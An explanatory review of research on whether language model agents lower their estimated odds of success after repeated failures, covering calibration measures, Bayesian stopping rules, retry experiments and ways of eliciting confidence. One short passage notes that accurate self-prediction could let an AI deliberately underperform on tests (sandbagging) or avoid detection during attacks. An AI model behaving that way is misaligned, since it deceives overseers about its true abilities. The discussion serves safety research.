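# Do language model agents revise their odds of success after repeated failures?

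## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

A language model agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that works on a task in repeated steps. At each step it takes an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, and uses the result to choose the next one. People use agents to write software, research questions on the web and operate other programs. Agents often fail several times during a task, and each failure is evidence about whether they will eventually succeed. Does an agent's estimate of its chance of success fall as it should when failures accumulate? And does the agent act on that estimate, for instance by stopping?

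In a hypothetical example, a coding agent has to repair a function that reads the dates on invoices. It is allowed 40 tool calls (single commands or file operations), and a small program called a test checks whether the repair works. Each time the test fails, a researcher asks the agent for the probability that it will pass before it runs out of calls.

| Failed test | Change just before it | Agent's answer |
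|---|---|---|
| 1 | Corrected the date pattern | 90% |
| 2 | Added a rule for two-digit years | 85% |
| 3 | Rewrote the whole function | 85% |
| 4 | Went back to the first version, slightly edited | 80% |
| 5 | Made nearly the same edit again | 80% |

The same error message, about a missing time-zone file, comes back all five times.

An *attempt* is one edit and its test run, which can visibly fail. The *trajectory* is the full record of actions and results on the task, which is also how *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) defines it. The *harness* is the ordinary program code around the model that runs the commands, passes back the results, counts the 40 calls and can end the run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as the model plus the harness. The distinction between the two matters for retrying because the harness ends a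 run at call 40, whatever the model's estimate of its odds of success.

### Odds of what?

"Odds" here means a probability between 0 and 100%, not a bookmaker's ratio. Whether a drop from 90% to 80% after repeated failures is too small depends on which event the probability describes. It could be the chance that the next edit passes the test, that the current trajectory succeeds before the calls run out, or that an agent of this kind would complete the task if it started afresh.

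The odds that the next attempt works can differ widely from the odds that the agent succeeds within its budget. Suppose an agent has the budget for five more edits, each with a 15% chance of working. The chance that at least one works depends on how the edits are related. If they are independent, it is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%. If they all depend on one unknown fact, so that either all would work or none would, it is 15%. If each edit addresses a different possible cause, only one of which can be the real one, it is 75%.

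Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that, when every step in a chain must succeed, multiplying accurate odds for each step can give the wrong odds for the whole trajectory. Suppose two steps depend on the same coin toss and both succeed only on heads. An estimate of 50% is right for each step, and multiplying the two gives 25%, but the chain succeeds half the time. If one step needs heads and the other tails, the product is still 25%, but the chain never succeeds. The simple product fits agents that retry even less well, because one failed step need not make the whole run fail.

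The chance that a fresh start would succeed is also different from the chance that the current run will. If 14 of 20 fresh runs would succeed, the agent's success rate on the task is 70%, however badly one particular run goes. An agent that answers 80% after five failures may be accurately reporting how hard such repairs usually are while ignoring its own record. The trajectory's chance of success is the one that matters for deciding whether to continue. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, gives another reason to prefer it, which is that long tasks allow many routes to the goal, so it is often harder to judge whether a single step was "correct" than whether the run succeeded.

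### From "I know" to "I succeed"

The formal version of this estimate comes from work on question answering. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced P(IK), the "probability that I know", which is the probability a model assigns to answering a given question correctly, without reference to any particular answer. To check it, they drew 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the true P(IK) was about two thirds. Despite its name, P(IK) measures success, not knowledge. In an example they credit to Owain Evans, a model is asked for any composite (non-prime) number up to 100, and it will be right about three times in four if it picks numbers at random.

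They also worried that a model trained to predict its own success might learn how hard a question is in general instead of whether that particular model can answer it. This concern applies directly to agents.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, extended the idea to P(IS), the "probability that I succeed":

P(IS) = P(an agent built on model M succeeds at task t, given information I)

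Here I is the information available when the question is asked. P(IK) concerns recall, such as naming the capital of France, whereas P(IS) concerns the outcome of a whole series of edits, commands and test runs, and I grows as the series proceeds. Before the first edit, I contains the bug report and the code, and P(IS) amounts to the success rate of fresh runs. After the fifth failure, I also contains five identical error messages, and P(IS) is now the chance that this trajectory will succeed. Under probability theory, how much the messages should lower P(IS) depends on what they indicate about the remaining attempts. The definition also allows the estimate to come from another copy of the model instead of the agent doing the work.

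### Stated odds and implied odds

The percentages in the invented case are *stated odds*, or verbal confidence, meaning the probability of eventual success that the agent reports when asked. *Implied odds* are inferred from the agent's choices. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models work contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. If the probability of success is p, accepting a contract is worth p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1 dollars on average. This is positive only when p is above one half, so an agent that accepts acts as if its odds were better than even.

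Whether an agent declines a contract or retries after a failure is weak evidence of how it rates its chances. An agent that avoids risk may decline a contract even if it puts its chance of success at 60%. An agent may also keep trying when it thinks success is unlikely. If another attempt costs 10 cents and a working repair is worth $10, trying again pays at any chance of success above 1%.

Stated and implied odds can also differ. Barkan and colleagues caution that the number a model reports may not be the one that guides its decisions. Psychologists have the same problem with people's self-reports. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) compared introspection to a telescope, which has to be studied to learn what it shows accurately and what it distorts. They proposed treating self-reports as data that need explaining, and stated odds should be treated the same way.

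### Scoring the estimates

A single forecast of 80% is hard to prove wrong, because one attempt can only succeed or fail. Scoring forecasts therefore requires many of them with known outcomes. The *base rate* is the share of tasks on which the agent succeeds, and *overconfidence* is the mean of the stated odds minus the base rate. If an agent's stated odds average 80% and it succeeds on half its tasks, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

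*Calibration* is a stricter standard, requiring that 70% of all attempts given a 70% forecast succeed, and likewise at every other level. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups forecasts of similar confidence into bins and averages the gap between mean forecast and success rate across the bins, giving more weight to bins with more forecasts. A perfect ECE is 0. The Brier score, which uses no bins, is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

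*Discrimination* is how well an agent's odds rank successes above failures, whatever their exact values. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the agent gave higher odds to a randomly picked success than to a randomly picked failure, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Three invented agents, each with four forecasts, show how these measures come apart. Each agent succeeds on two tasks out of four.

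| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, succeeds | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Task 2, succeeds | 50% | 90% | 30% |
| Task 3, fails | 50% | 80% | 70% |
| Task 4, fails | 50% | 80% | 30% |
| Overconfidence | 0 | +35 points | 0 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.29 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts can't help decide which run to stop because they are the same for successes and failures. Agent B is far too optimistic, yet a harness that stopped every run with a forecast below 85% would sort all four runs correctly. Agent C's average overconfidence is zero only because its errors cancel.

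The Brier score, where lower is better, ranks A ahead of B even though only B separates easy cases from hard ones. Lin and colleagues explain that the score combines a penalty for miscalibration, a credit for separating easy cases from hard ones, and a fixed term set by the base rate. For A that is 0 − 0 + 0.25, and for B it is 0.325 − 0.25 + 0.25. B gets full credit for separation but a larger penalty for miscalibration, mostly because its 80% forecasts are far too high. Someone with enough of B's past results could correct this by reading 90% as near-certain success and 80% as near-certain failure. The same kind of correction wouldn't help A, because its forecasts don't separate the cases at all.

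The same distinction applies to revision after failure. If an agent lowered its stated odds by the same amount in every long run, it would be less overconfident, but the odds would still not separate the runs in which it recovers from those in which it doesn't.

An agent's estimates can be calibrated at the start of a run but not later. Suppose 70% of all runs succeed, but only 30% of those that reach a fifth failure do. An agent that always answers 70% is calibrated at the start but 40 points overconfident after the fifth failure. Lin and colleagues therefore define calibration separately at each checkpoint, among the runs that reach it, so that early underconfidence cannot offset later overconfidence. Pooling steps and tasks can also inflate measures of discrimination. As Hathidara points out, a high AUROC over all steps of all tasks may reflect only that some tasks are easy or that some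 runs are near their end. Comparing runs of the same task at the same step removes both explanations and tests whether the agent can tell a good attempt from a bad one.

### Having an estimate and using it

An agent is *monitoring* when it estimates its odds of success, and exercising *control* when it acts on that estimate. The terms come from Nelson and Narens, who described human memory as having two levels. Through monitoring, the upper level receives information about how the lower level's work is going. Through control, it can start, continue or end an action. The two processes are logically independent, and one of Nelson and Narens's diagrams shows a mechanism that has information about a system but no power over it.

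Agents can have the same defect. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) describes it as monitoring without control, where a model has signals about its own reliability but does not use them to choose actions.

Suppose five more attempts at the invoice repair would cost $6 in computing, and an engineer would charge $60 to do the job. Success saves the engineer's fee, so the attempts are worth making only if the chance that one of them succeeds is above 10%. If the true chance is 5%, an agent that estimates 80% and continues is acting sensibly on a bad estimate, while an agent that estimates 5% and continues has a good estimate but does not act on it. Both logs contain the same sixth edit, but better forecasting would help only the first agent.

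*Over-persistence* is continuing to try when the evidence in a trajectory shows that further attempts cannot succeed, for example because the time-zone file exists nowhere the agent can reach. Its most recognisable form in a log is a *retry loop*, a stretch of identical or nearly identical failing actions that make no progress. Both terms apply whether monitoring or control broke down.

Deciding when to stop requires more than accurate odds. Lin and colleagues base the decision on the *intervention advantage*, the expected value of stepping in now minus the expected value of letting the agent continue. In the invoice case, calling the engineer at once costs $60. Continuing, and calling the engineer only if the attempts fail, costs $6 plus 95% of $60, or $63 on average, so the intervention advantage is $3. Even at the same odds, the decision also depends on the damage a failed attempt can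 do, since opening the wrong file is easy to undo but sending an email to the wrong person may not be.

An agent's estimates of its odds matter most plainly because poor estimates can lead to wasted attempts, but they also affect what reaches a person. Kaddour and colleagues link each estimate to a decision based on when it is made. An estimate before the start bears on whether to commit resources, one during the run on whether to stop early or call someone in, and one at the end on whether a human should review the result. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) argues that a system that succeeds less often but flags its failures can be the better one to work with.

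Good self-prediction can help or harm safety, depending on who uses it and for what. People who rely on an agent's own assessment to oversee it need that assessment to be sound. But Barkan and colleagues point out that a failed action in a cyberattack can lead to detection, so an agent that can predict which actions will fail is more useful to an attacker. They add that self-prediction matters for sandbagging, which means deliberately scoring below one's true ability on a test. To hit a chosen score, a model has to predict accurately which questions it could have solved.

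## What the odds should do after repeated failures

A failed repair may mean that the bug is hard for this agent, that the test program is broken, or only that one of several possible causes has been ruled out. The odds should change differently in each case. When a failure rules out a cause, the odds that the next attempt succeeds should go up.

### An unknown success rate

Suppose an agent succeeds at each attempt with some fixed probability p, but doesn't know what p is. Before the first attempt it treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then weights each value of p by how well it predicts what happened. The chance of k failures in a row is (1 − p)ᵏ, so after several failures the low values of p carry most of the weight. The weighted average of p is the chance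 that the next attempt succeeds:

P(next attempt succeeds, after k failures) = 1/(k + 2)

For an agent with a total budget of N attempts, N − k remain after k failures. Averaging (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ over the same weights gives the chance that all of them fail, which is (k + 1)/(N + 1). The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

P(success within the budget, after k failures) = (N − k)/(N + 1)

| Failures so far | Next attempt succeeds | Success within 10 attempts in total |
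|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Few agents should start from complete ignorance, and the more firmly an agent holds its initial estimate, the less it should revise it. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general prior, the beta distribution, with parameters α and β. The chance of success is α/(α + β) on the first attempt and α/(α + β + n) after n failures. The uniform prior is the case α = β = 1. The sum α + β measures how firmly the agent holds its initial estimate, in units of past attempts. If five straight failures lower the chance of success on the next attempt only from 90% to 80%, α + β must be 40, as if the agent had already seen 36 successes in 40 similar attempts. A revision that small is reasonable only for an agent with that kind of record.

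### A tool that may be broken

Sometimes an agent is unsure whether its tools work. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a search tool works, that a working tool succeeds on half of all searches, and that a broken one always fails. The odds that the tool works start at 4 to 1. A failure is half as likely with a working tool as with a broken one, so each failure halves those odds. After k failures, the probability that the tool works is 4/(4 + 2ᵏ), and the chance that the next search succeeds is half that.

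| Failures so far | Tool works | Next search succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

The first failure changes little, but five in a row are close to decisive. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, make the same point about agents that depend on a search tool. One useless result is weak evidence that the source has failed, because a reworded query may work or the source may recover. If an agent stops querying a source at the first useless result, it gives up on every source that would have recovered, but if it never stops, it uses up its whole budget on those that won't. They add that an agent should count only the useless results since the last useful one, because a useful result shows that the source has recovered.

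### Where to stop

If the agent gains 1 point for success and loses 0.08 points for each search, another search is worth making as long as its chance of success is above 8%. After four failures the chance is 10%, so the agent should search a fifth time. After a fifth failure the chance is under 6%, so it should stop. Planning further ahead doesn't change this, because each later search has an even lower chance of success.

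The averages confirm this. An agent that quits after one failure earns 0.40 − 0.08, or 0.32. An agent with a limit of five searches earns 0.57, and one with a limit of ten earns 0.51, because it runs so many searches with broken tools.

Five failures don't always justify stopping, though. With the same threshold of 0.08, an agent with an unknown success rate and a uniform prior should continue until its eleventh failure, because its estimated chance of success after k failures, 1/(k + 2), stays above 0.08 until then. The stopping point also depends on the penalty for each attempt. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues deducted 0.05 per tool call and awarded 1 for a correct answer. With the broken tool above, that penalty would justify a sixth search but not a seventh.

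The calculation is related to the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Wald's test compares two hypotheses by keeping a running ratio of how well each predicts the data. It multiplies the ratio by a new factor after each observation and stops when the ratio crosses an upper or lower bound. In the search example, the ratio starts at 4 and halves with each failure. The cost of 0.08 puts the lower bound at a 16% chance that the tool works, a ratio of about 0.19. Four failures bring the ratio to 0.25, and the fifth brings it to 0.125, below the bound. The example needs no upper bound because a success ends the task. Wald set his bounds by the error rates an inspector would tolerate, whereas this example sets its bound by cost. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026) applies a similar rule to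 sampling from a language model, drawing answers one at a time and stopping once the probability of a hypothesis about them reaches a preset level.

### When the odds should hold or rise

A failure that eliminates an option can be good news for the next attempt. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, describe a search for a letter that is in one of eight desk drawers with probability 80% and somewhere else with probability 20%. Each drawer is equally likely. If L is the starting probability that the letter is in the desk and n the number of drawers, then after i empty drawers:

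P(letter is in the desk) = L(n − i)/(n − Li)

P(letter is in the next drawer) = L/(n − Li)

After four of the desk's eight drawers turn out to be empty, the chance that the letter is in the desk has dropped from 80% to 67%, while the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17%. After seven, both chances are 33%. The same reasoning applies to a coding agent that checks eight files for the source of a bug, provided each check rules out a file. If an agent makes the same edit twice, the second attempt rules out nothing new.

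Judging the next attempt on its own gives the wrong answer here. Suppose finding the letter is worth 1 point and opening a drawer loses 0.12 points. The first drawer has only a 10% chance of holding the letter, so on its own it isn't worth opening. But a full search finds the letter 80% of the time and opens 5.2 drawers on average, for a loss of 0.62 points, so the search as a whole is worthwhile. The agent should start anyway and keep going, because each empty drawer raises the chance that the next one holds the letter.

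Some faults clear by themselves. If a server rejects 30% of requests at random, and the agent has good reason to trust that figure, the next request has a 70% chance of success however many have just failed. If an outage has a limited length, the odds on the next attempt can even rise. Zhang and colleagues built an environment in which a search tool followed one of six patterns: it worked throughout, failed throughout, recovered after one, two or three failures, or worked twice and then failed for good. Suppose an agent knew these patterns and thought them equally likely. After one useless result, four patterns would remain, and the next result would be useful in only one of them, a chance of one in four. That chance would rise to one in three after a second useless result and one in two after a third, then drop to zero after a fourth, because only the permanent failure would fit. The chance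 that the tool would recover at all would fall from three in four to two in three, then to one in two, then to zero. The agents in the experiment did not know the list, so they had reason to be more patient than this, and the harness rule that the researchers tested took effect only after five useless results.

The odds can also rise because the agent tries something different. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) gives a formula for the gain from switching approach after a first failure, when each approach has a fixed success rate. Switching helps when, averaged over failed first attempts, the alternatives have a higher success rate than the approach just tried. Suppose one approach works 20% of the time and another works 60% of the time. An agent that starts with the worse one three times in four succeeds within two attempts 48% of the time if it repeats the same approach and 68% if it switches.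 If it starts with the better one three times in four, repeating gives 72% and switching still gives 68%. So a change of approach justifies higher odds only if the new approach is better than the old one.

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, tested one simple form of switching. They gave models six attempts at each problem in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and compared continuous debugging with wiping the conversation partway and restarting from the problem statement. Restarting raised the final score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from 72.6% to 82.3%, and that of DeepSeek-Coder-V2 from 84.1% to 92.1%. For several stronger models the score changed by a point or two, and twice it fell slightly. These are old models on easy problems, but both conditions allowed the same number of attempts, so for the models that gained, restarting must have given a better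 chance of success than continuing.

### Fewer attempts left

The odds of finishing within a budget also fall when the agent learns nothing from its failures, because fewer attempts remain. Suppose the chance of success on each attempt is known and stays at 30%. The agent then has a 97% chance of succeeding with ten attempts left, 83% with five, and 30% with one.

Usually both causes lower the odds. In the first table, the chance of success within ten attempts fell from 0.91 to 0.45 after five failures. If the agent were then given ten more attempts instead of the remaining five, its chance would rise to 10/16, or 0.63. By this calculation, about 28 points of the fall come from the evidence and 17 from the lost attempts. A researcher who asks an agent for its odds without telling it how many attempts remain can't determine which revision would have been correct.

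Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured an agent's true odds of success during real coding runs. The agent used the open model Qwen3.6-27B and had 100 steps per task on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues from GitHub with tests that check each repair. They took 47 failed runs, rebuilt the exact state of the computer at many points along each, and let the agent continue repeatedly from each point with the steps it had left, for an average of 331 continuations per run. The share of continuations that succeeded is the probability an ideal forecaster would have given at that point. In every run, this probability starts at the agent's success rate on the task and ends at zero.

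In the median run, the largest drop in the chance of success came 28% of the way through, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came at or before the agent's first edit. The step that caused it usually looked harmless, such as reading a file. In one run, a search command at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the code, and successful continuations fell from 9 in 32 to none in 32. A failing test often reveals a drop that happened earlier. An agent that can see only its tests can't be expected to notice the drop when it happens, but it should lower its odds of success by a lot once a test fails.

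For the first ten runs, Shen and colleagues repeated the measurement with the full 100 steps restored at every point. In some runs the largest drop then came later, so part of the original drop came from having fewer steps left. With a weaker agent, Qwen3.5-9B, more than half of all continuations ran out of steps, and restoring the budget moved the largest drop in all ten runs they checked. For that agent, having too few steps left was almost the same as having lost the task.

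The curves also show when to start over, which is when a fresh run with the remaining steps has a better chance of success than the current one. The estimates favoured restarting after seven steps on average. Actual restarts at those points succeeded 39% of the time, against an estimated 26% for continuing.

### How fast success rates fall in practice

Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave seven models up to five attempts at short Python problems and showed each model the error message from its last attempt. The published figures are running totals, so the success rate of each attempt is the number of problems solved in that round divided by the number still unsolved when the round began. The rates here are for two of the models on the 257 problems of the MBPP benchmark.

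| Attempt | Uniform prior | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56% | 64% |
| 2 | 33% | 25% | 64% |
| 3 | 25% | 8% | 38% |
| 4 | 20% | 4% | 20% |
| 5 | 17% | 3% | 6% |

Llama's success rate fell much faster than the uniform prior predicts. Gemini did as well on its second attempt as on its first, even though only the problems it had failed were left, presumably because the error message helped enough to offset the greater difficulty of those problems. Cutting its odds by a third after one failure, as the formula requires, would have been a mistake. The counts are tiny by the fifth attempt, when Gemini had about 17 problems left and solved one.

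The success rate on whole tasks also drops after a failure, even without an error message. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 mini on 75 real bugs from Python projects. It passed on 268 of 449 first attempts, or 60%. When they retried each of the 181 failures from scratch, with no record of the failure, 30% passed, half the first-attempt rate. A beta prior that reproduces both rates has α of about 0.6 and β of about 0.4, which implies that most bugs are either easy for the agent or close to impossible. This prior would put the next attempt's chance of success at about 15% after three failures and 10% after five, but two numbers aren't enough to test a model with two parameters.

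Shen and colleagues' results point the same way. Over eight runs per task, their main agent solved 77 of 150 tasks every time and never solved 28. Those 28 tasks account for roughly six in ten of all its failed runs, so a failure was strong evidence that the task was beyond the agent. The odds fell more gradually for a cloud-diagnosis agent in *AOI* (2026), which solved 31% of cases in one run, 51% within two and 66% within five. A second run therefore solved 29% of the cases that the first had failed, a third solved 14% of those still unsolved, and the fourth and fifth each solved about 10% of the remainder.

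An agent that treated its attempts as independent would greatly overestimate its chance of success on a retry. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, cites a vendor's report of 76.1% success within one attempt on SWE-bench Verified and 81.2% within three. Independent attempts would have given 98.6% within three, and the reported figures imply that each retry worked only about 11% of the time. Yang argues that the failed attempt stays in the agent's context (the text the model reads before each step) and makes later errors more likely. The evidence for this is thin. Yang's model of retries fits the reported figures closely, but the retry rate was calculated from those same figures, so the fit doesn't support the explanation. Another agent in the same paper started each attempt without the old ones in its context, and it still reached only 49.5% in five tries, compared with the 86.7% expected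 if attempts were independent. Differences in difficulty between tasks are enough to produce that kind of shortfall, as Yang accepts for the fresh-start case.

Ye and colleagues also gave the agent a record of its failed attempt. Every form of record they tried raised the success rate by 5 to 10 points over a plain retry, though none of the gains was statistically significant. This doesn't fit well with the idea that earlier failures generally hurt later attempts, but Adnan and Kuhn's restarts suggest that they did for some older models. In either case, the agent should lower its odds after a failure. What it should do next depends on the cause, because clearing the context helps only if the context is the problem.

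Failures within a single run can be just as informative. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an early result from SWE-agent, a coding agent that ran on GPT-4. The agent's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after one failed edit.

Lower odds also make each extra success more expensive. Huang (2026), in *The Retry Tax*, reordered existing benchmark runs of the coding agent OpenHands to simulate retries from a clean start. Allowing four attempts instead of one raised completion from 59.7% to 70.0% and the average cost per completed task from about $0.70 to $1.32. The extra completions alone work out at nearly $5 each.

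After a long run of failures, the odds are lower than the uniform prior suggests. Under the beta model, the chance of success after n failures is roughly α/n when n is large. Meir and colleagues estimated α at 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, so after 15 failures on one problem the next attempt has about a 2% chance, compared with 6% under the uniform prior. They also prove that, if attempts at each problem are independent, an agent with several problems solves the most within its budget by moving on after every failure and returning to a problem only after trying all the others. Another attempt at a failed problem may therefore be a poor use of the budget while an untried problem remains, even if the attempt looks worthwhile on its own.

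### Revisions that average out to zero

How much an agent should revise its odds depends on details that a researcher often doesn't have. But in every case above, whatever the prior and whatever the failures mean, a forecaster who uses all the available information should expect its next revision to be zero on average. Probability theorists call this the martingale property.

The proof is short. Let Y be 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. The forecast at step t is the expected value of Y given what the agent knows at that point, and the forecast at step t + 1 is the expected value of Y given that and one more result. Averaging the second forecast over all the results that could arrive gives back the first:

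E[next forecast, given what is known now] = current forecast

The ten-attempt example illustrates this property. Before the first attempt, the forecast is 10/11. The attempt is equally likely to succeed, which raises the forecast to 1, or fail, which lowers it to 9/11, and the average of the two is 10/11. After five failures, the forecast is 5/11 and the sixth attempt has a one in seven chance of success. The forecast will therefore probably fall to 4/11, but the small chance of a rise to 1 keeps the average at 5/11. When the next attempt is unlikely to succeed, an agent should usually expect its forecast to fall slightly, even though the average change is zero. The common description of the property as "the direction of a revision is unpredictable" therefore isn't quite right.

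Across many runs, it follows that the mean forecast stays at the base rate from the first step to the last, while the forecasts for individual runs spread out. Suppose 35% of runs succeed. Runs that will succeed and runs that will fail look alike at the start, and as evidence comes in their forecasts separate. The two group means have to balance:

0.35 × (mean for successes) + 0.65 × (mean for failures) = 0.35

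If the successes average 0.70 at some point, the failures must average (0.35 − 0.245)/0.65, or 0.16.

| Mean odds in runs that later succeed | Mean odds in runs that later fail |
|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 |

For a calibrated forecaster with base rate b, the mean forecast on successful runs exceeds the mean on failed runs by the variance of the forecasts divided by b(1 − b). New evidence never reduces that variance, so the mean on successful runs can only rise or stay the same, and the mean on failed runs can only fall or stay the same. An agent whose forecasts on failed runs still average 0.60 late in the task would therefore be miscalibrated at any base rate below 60%, whatever it forecast on successful runs.

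The average has to include runs that have already ended, counted as 1 if they succeeded and 0 if they failed. In the ten-attempt example, five-sixths of runs succeed within the first five attempts, and those still going have a forecast of 5/11. If only the unfinished runs are averaged, the mean appears to fall from 0.91 to 0.45, but it stays at 0.91 when the finished runs are included.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn the martingale property into a test that can be run without knowing the outcomes. They regress each revision on the previous estimate. For a rational forecaster the slope is zero. They found positive slopes widely in language models, which means that high estimates tend to rise and low ones tend to fall. The slope does not reveal one fault that matters for failing agents. If an agent starts every task 30 points too high and lowers its estimate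 by the same amount each time, the slope is zero, and the error appears only in the regression's constant term, which their score leaves out. The test also does not detect overconfidence in an agent that answers 80% at every step of every run. Its revisions are all zero, so it satisfies the martingale property, but at a base rate of 35% it is 45 points overconfident throughout.

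## How an agent's odds are elicited and scored during a task

To test whether an agent revises its odds of success, researchers need its estimate at several points in a run. They can ask the agent during the run, ask a copy of it or a separate model, or infer the estimate from what the agent writes and chooses. Each method has drawbacks. Even when the estimates are accurate, averaging them over the wrong runs can make it look as if the agent revised its odds when it didn't.

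### Asking the agent as it works

The method that uses the fewest tokens is a confidence tag with every action, which adds only a few per step. Hathidara told an agent to choose one action and then "output your confidence that THIS EPISODE will ultimately succeed", as a whole number from 0 to 100 inside a pair of tags. The agent writes the number before seeing the action's result, so the number given with the fifth edit reflects only the four earlier failures.

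Small models often leave the tag out. Before any training, Qwen2.5-7B produced a valid tag only 8% of the time on recorded runs from WebShop, a simulated online shop. The same model produced one 97.8% of the time when it acted live in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played through text. Hathidara counted each missing tag as 50%, which makes an agent look worse at telling success from failure. On recorded ALFWorld runs, AUROC was 0.52 with these substitutes included and 0.61 on only the steps that had real tags. Dropping the untagged steps can also skew the result, because an agent may skip the tag more often when a run is going badly. In WebShop, dropping them would have left 265 steps, only two of them from successful runs.

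A valid tag may also be uninformative. In a check on 64 ALFWorld tasks, the model always chose its most likely next token and answered exactly 50% at the first step of every task.

Asking for the odds in a separate message after every tool call makes the question harder to skip. Barkan and colleagues gave coding agents 70 tool calls per task. After each call, they told the agent how many it had used and asked how likely it was to fix the issue "with your remaining tool calls". This put up to 70 extra exchanges per task in the agent's own conversation, so the agent could see its earlier answers and may have repeated them. Each message also reminded the agent how to declare itself finished, which may have prompted some agents to stop.

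Barkan and colleagues also told their agents, "You are not being evaluated for your ability to succeed at the task", and said they were being evaluated on the accuracy of their estimates. This is a sensible way to discourage inflated estimates. But an agent repairing software for a customer has no such instruction, and its estimates may be less careful.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested whether where an agent reports its confidence affects how well that confidence predicts failure. A web-research agent reported its confidence in a field of the tool call, in a tag just before the tool call, or in reply to a separate question after each step. With all three methods, confidence predicted failure poorly until late in the run and much better at the end. The comparison used one model and measured only AUROC, which depends only on how the estimates rank runs, so the methods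 could still differ in how high their estimates were.

### Asking outside the run

Using a separate assessor avoids disturbing the run. After 25%, 50% and 75% of the agent's steps, Kaddour and colleagues showed another copy of the same model the trajectory so far and asked it to judge the agent's progress. The assessor could read files and search the code but not change anything. This method costs far more than a tag. Reviews of finished repairs cost $0.23 on average, and three mid-run checks at that price would add about $0.70 to each run.

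An assessor's estimates depend heavily on its instructions. When Kaddour and colleagues told assessors to look for bugs instead of checking that a repair was correct, average estimates fell by up to 15 points and the price rose to $0.52. For GPT-5.2-Codex, estimates fell almost equally for repairs that worked and repairs that didn't (11 and 12 points), so the new wording barely helped it tell them apart. The mid-run prompt listed "Signs of confusion?" as something to consider. Longer runs usually contain more of these signs, so that wording alone could lower the estimate as a run goes on.

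The estimated odds also depend on which model gives them. On 25 tasks, GPT gave its own repairs an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%. Kaddour and colleagues read this as GPT favoring its own work. But Gemini also rated GPT's repairs above its own (91% against 72%), and GPT succeeded more often over the full 100 tasks (35% against 22%), so some of the gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

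To ask a *forked question*, the researcher copies the agent's conversation, asks the question in the copy, and discards the copy after the reply. Zhang and colleagues used forks to ask, "was the LAST observation useful for answering the original question?" and allowed a one-word answer. They could also ask after a run had ended, by replaying the recorded run. The reply is short, but the model has to process the whole conversation each time, so asking at every step of a long run takes a lot of computation.

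A fork shows how the model answers a question, but not whether the agent considered that question during the run. If the forked estimate is 5% and the agent carries on regardless, it may have ignored its own estimate or never made one. Zhang and colleagues could check this for judgments of usefulness, because agents often stated them unprompted in their reasoning. For four open models, the unprompted judgments matched the forked ones at 87–96% of decision points. A similar check for odds of success would be harder, because agents would have to state probabilities unprompted.

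Zhang and colleagues also used forks to ask the agent for its chance of a correct answer "if you kept consulting this knowledge base" and "if you gave your best answer right now". If continuing gives the agent a 30% chance, it should continue when its current best guess has a 5% chance of being right, but answer immediately when that guess has a 40% chance.

### Inferring the odds without asking

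An agent's choices reveal its odds only to someone who knows its attitude to risk. Barkan and colleagues estimated this attitude from their $1 contracts. For each level of profit so far, they looked for the stated probability that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones, and a single cut-off predicted nearly all of each model's decisions. All the models were risk-averse. Suppose an agent that has earned nothing so far has a cut-off of 70%. At the cut-off it is indifferent between accepting and declining, so:

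0.7 × (value of gaining $1) = 0.3 × (cost of losing $1)

To this agent, losing a dollar matters 2.3 times as much as gaining one. When it declines a contract, its odds are below 70%.

Barkan and colleagues take the close fit as support for the idea that models act on the odds they state. But the prompt's format could account for much of the fit, because each model wrote its probability and then its decision on the same line. The prompt also included the instruction to "decline any contract on which you're not confident you can succeed", which could account for much of the models' caution.

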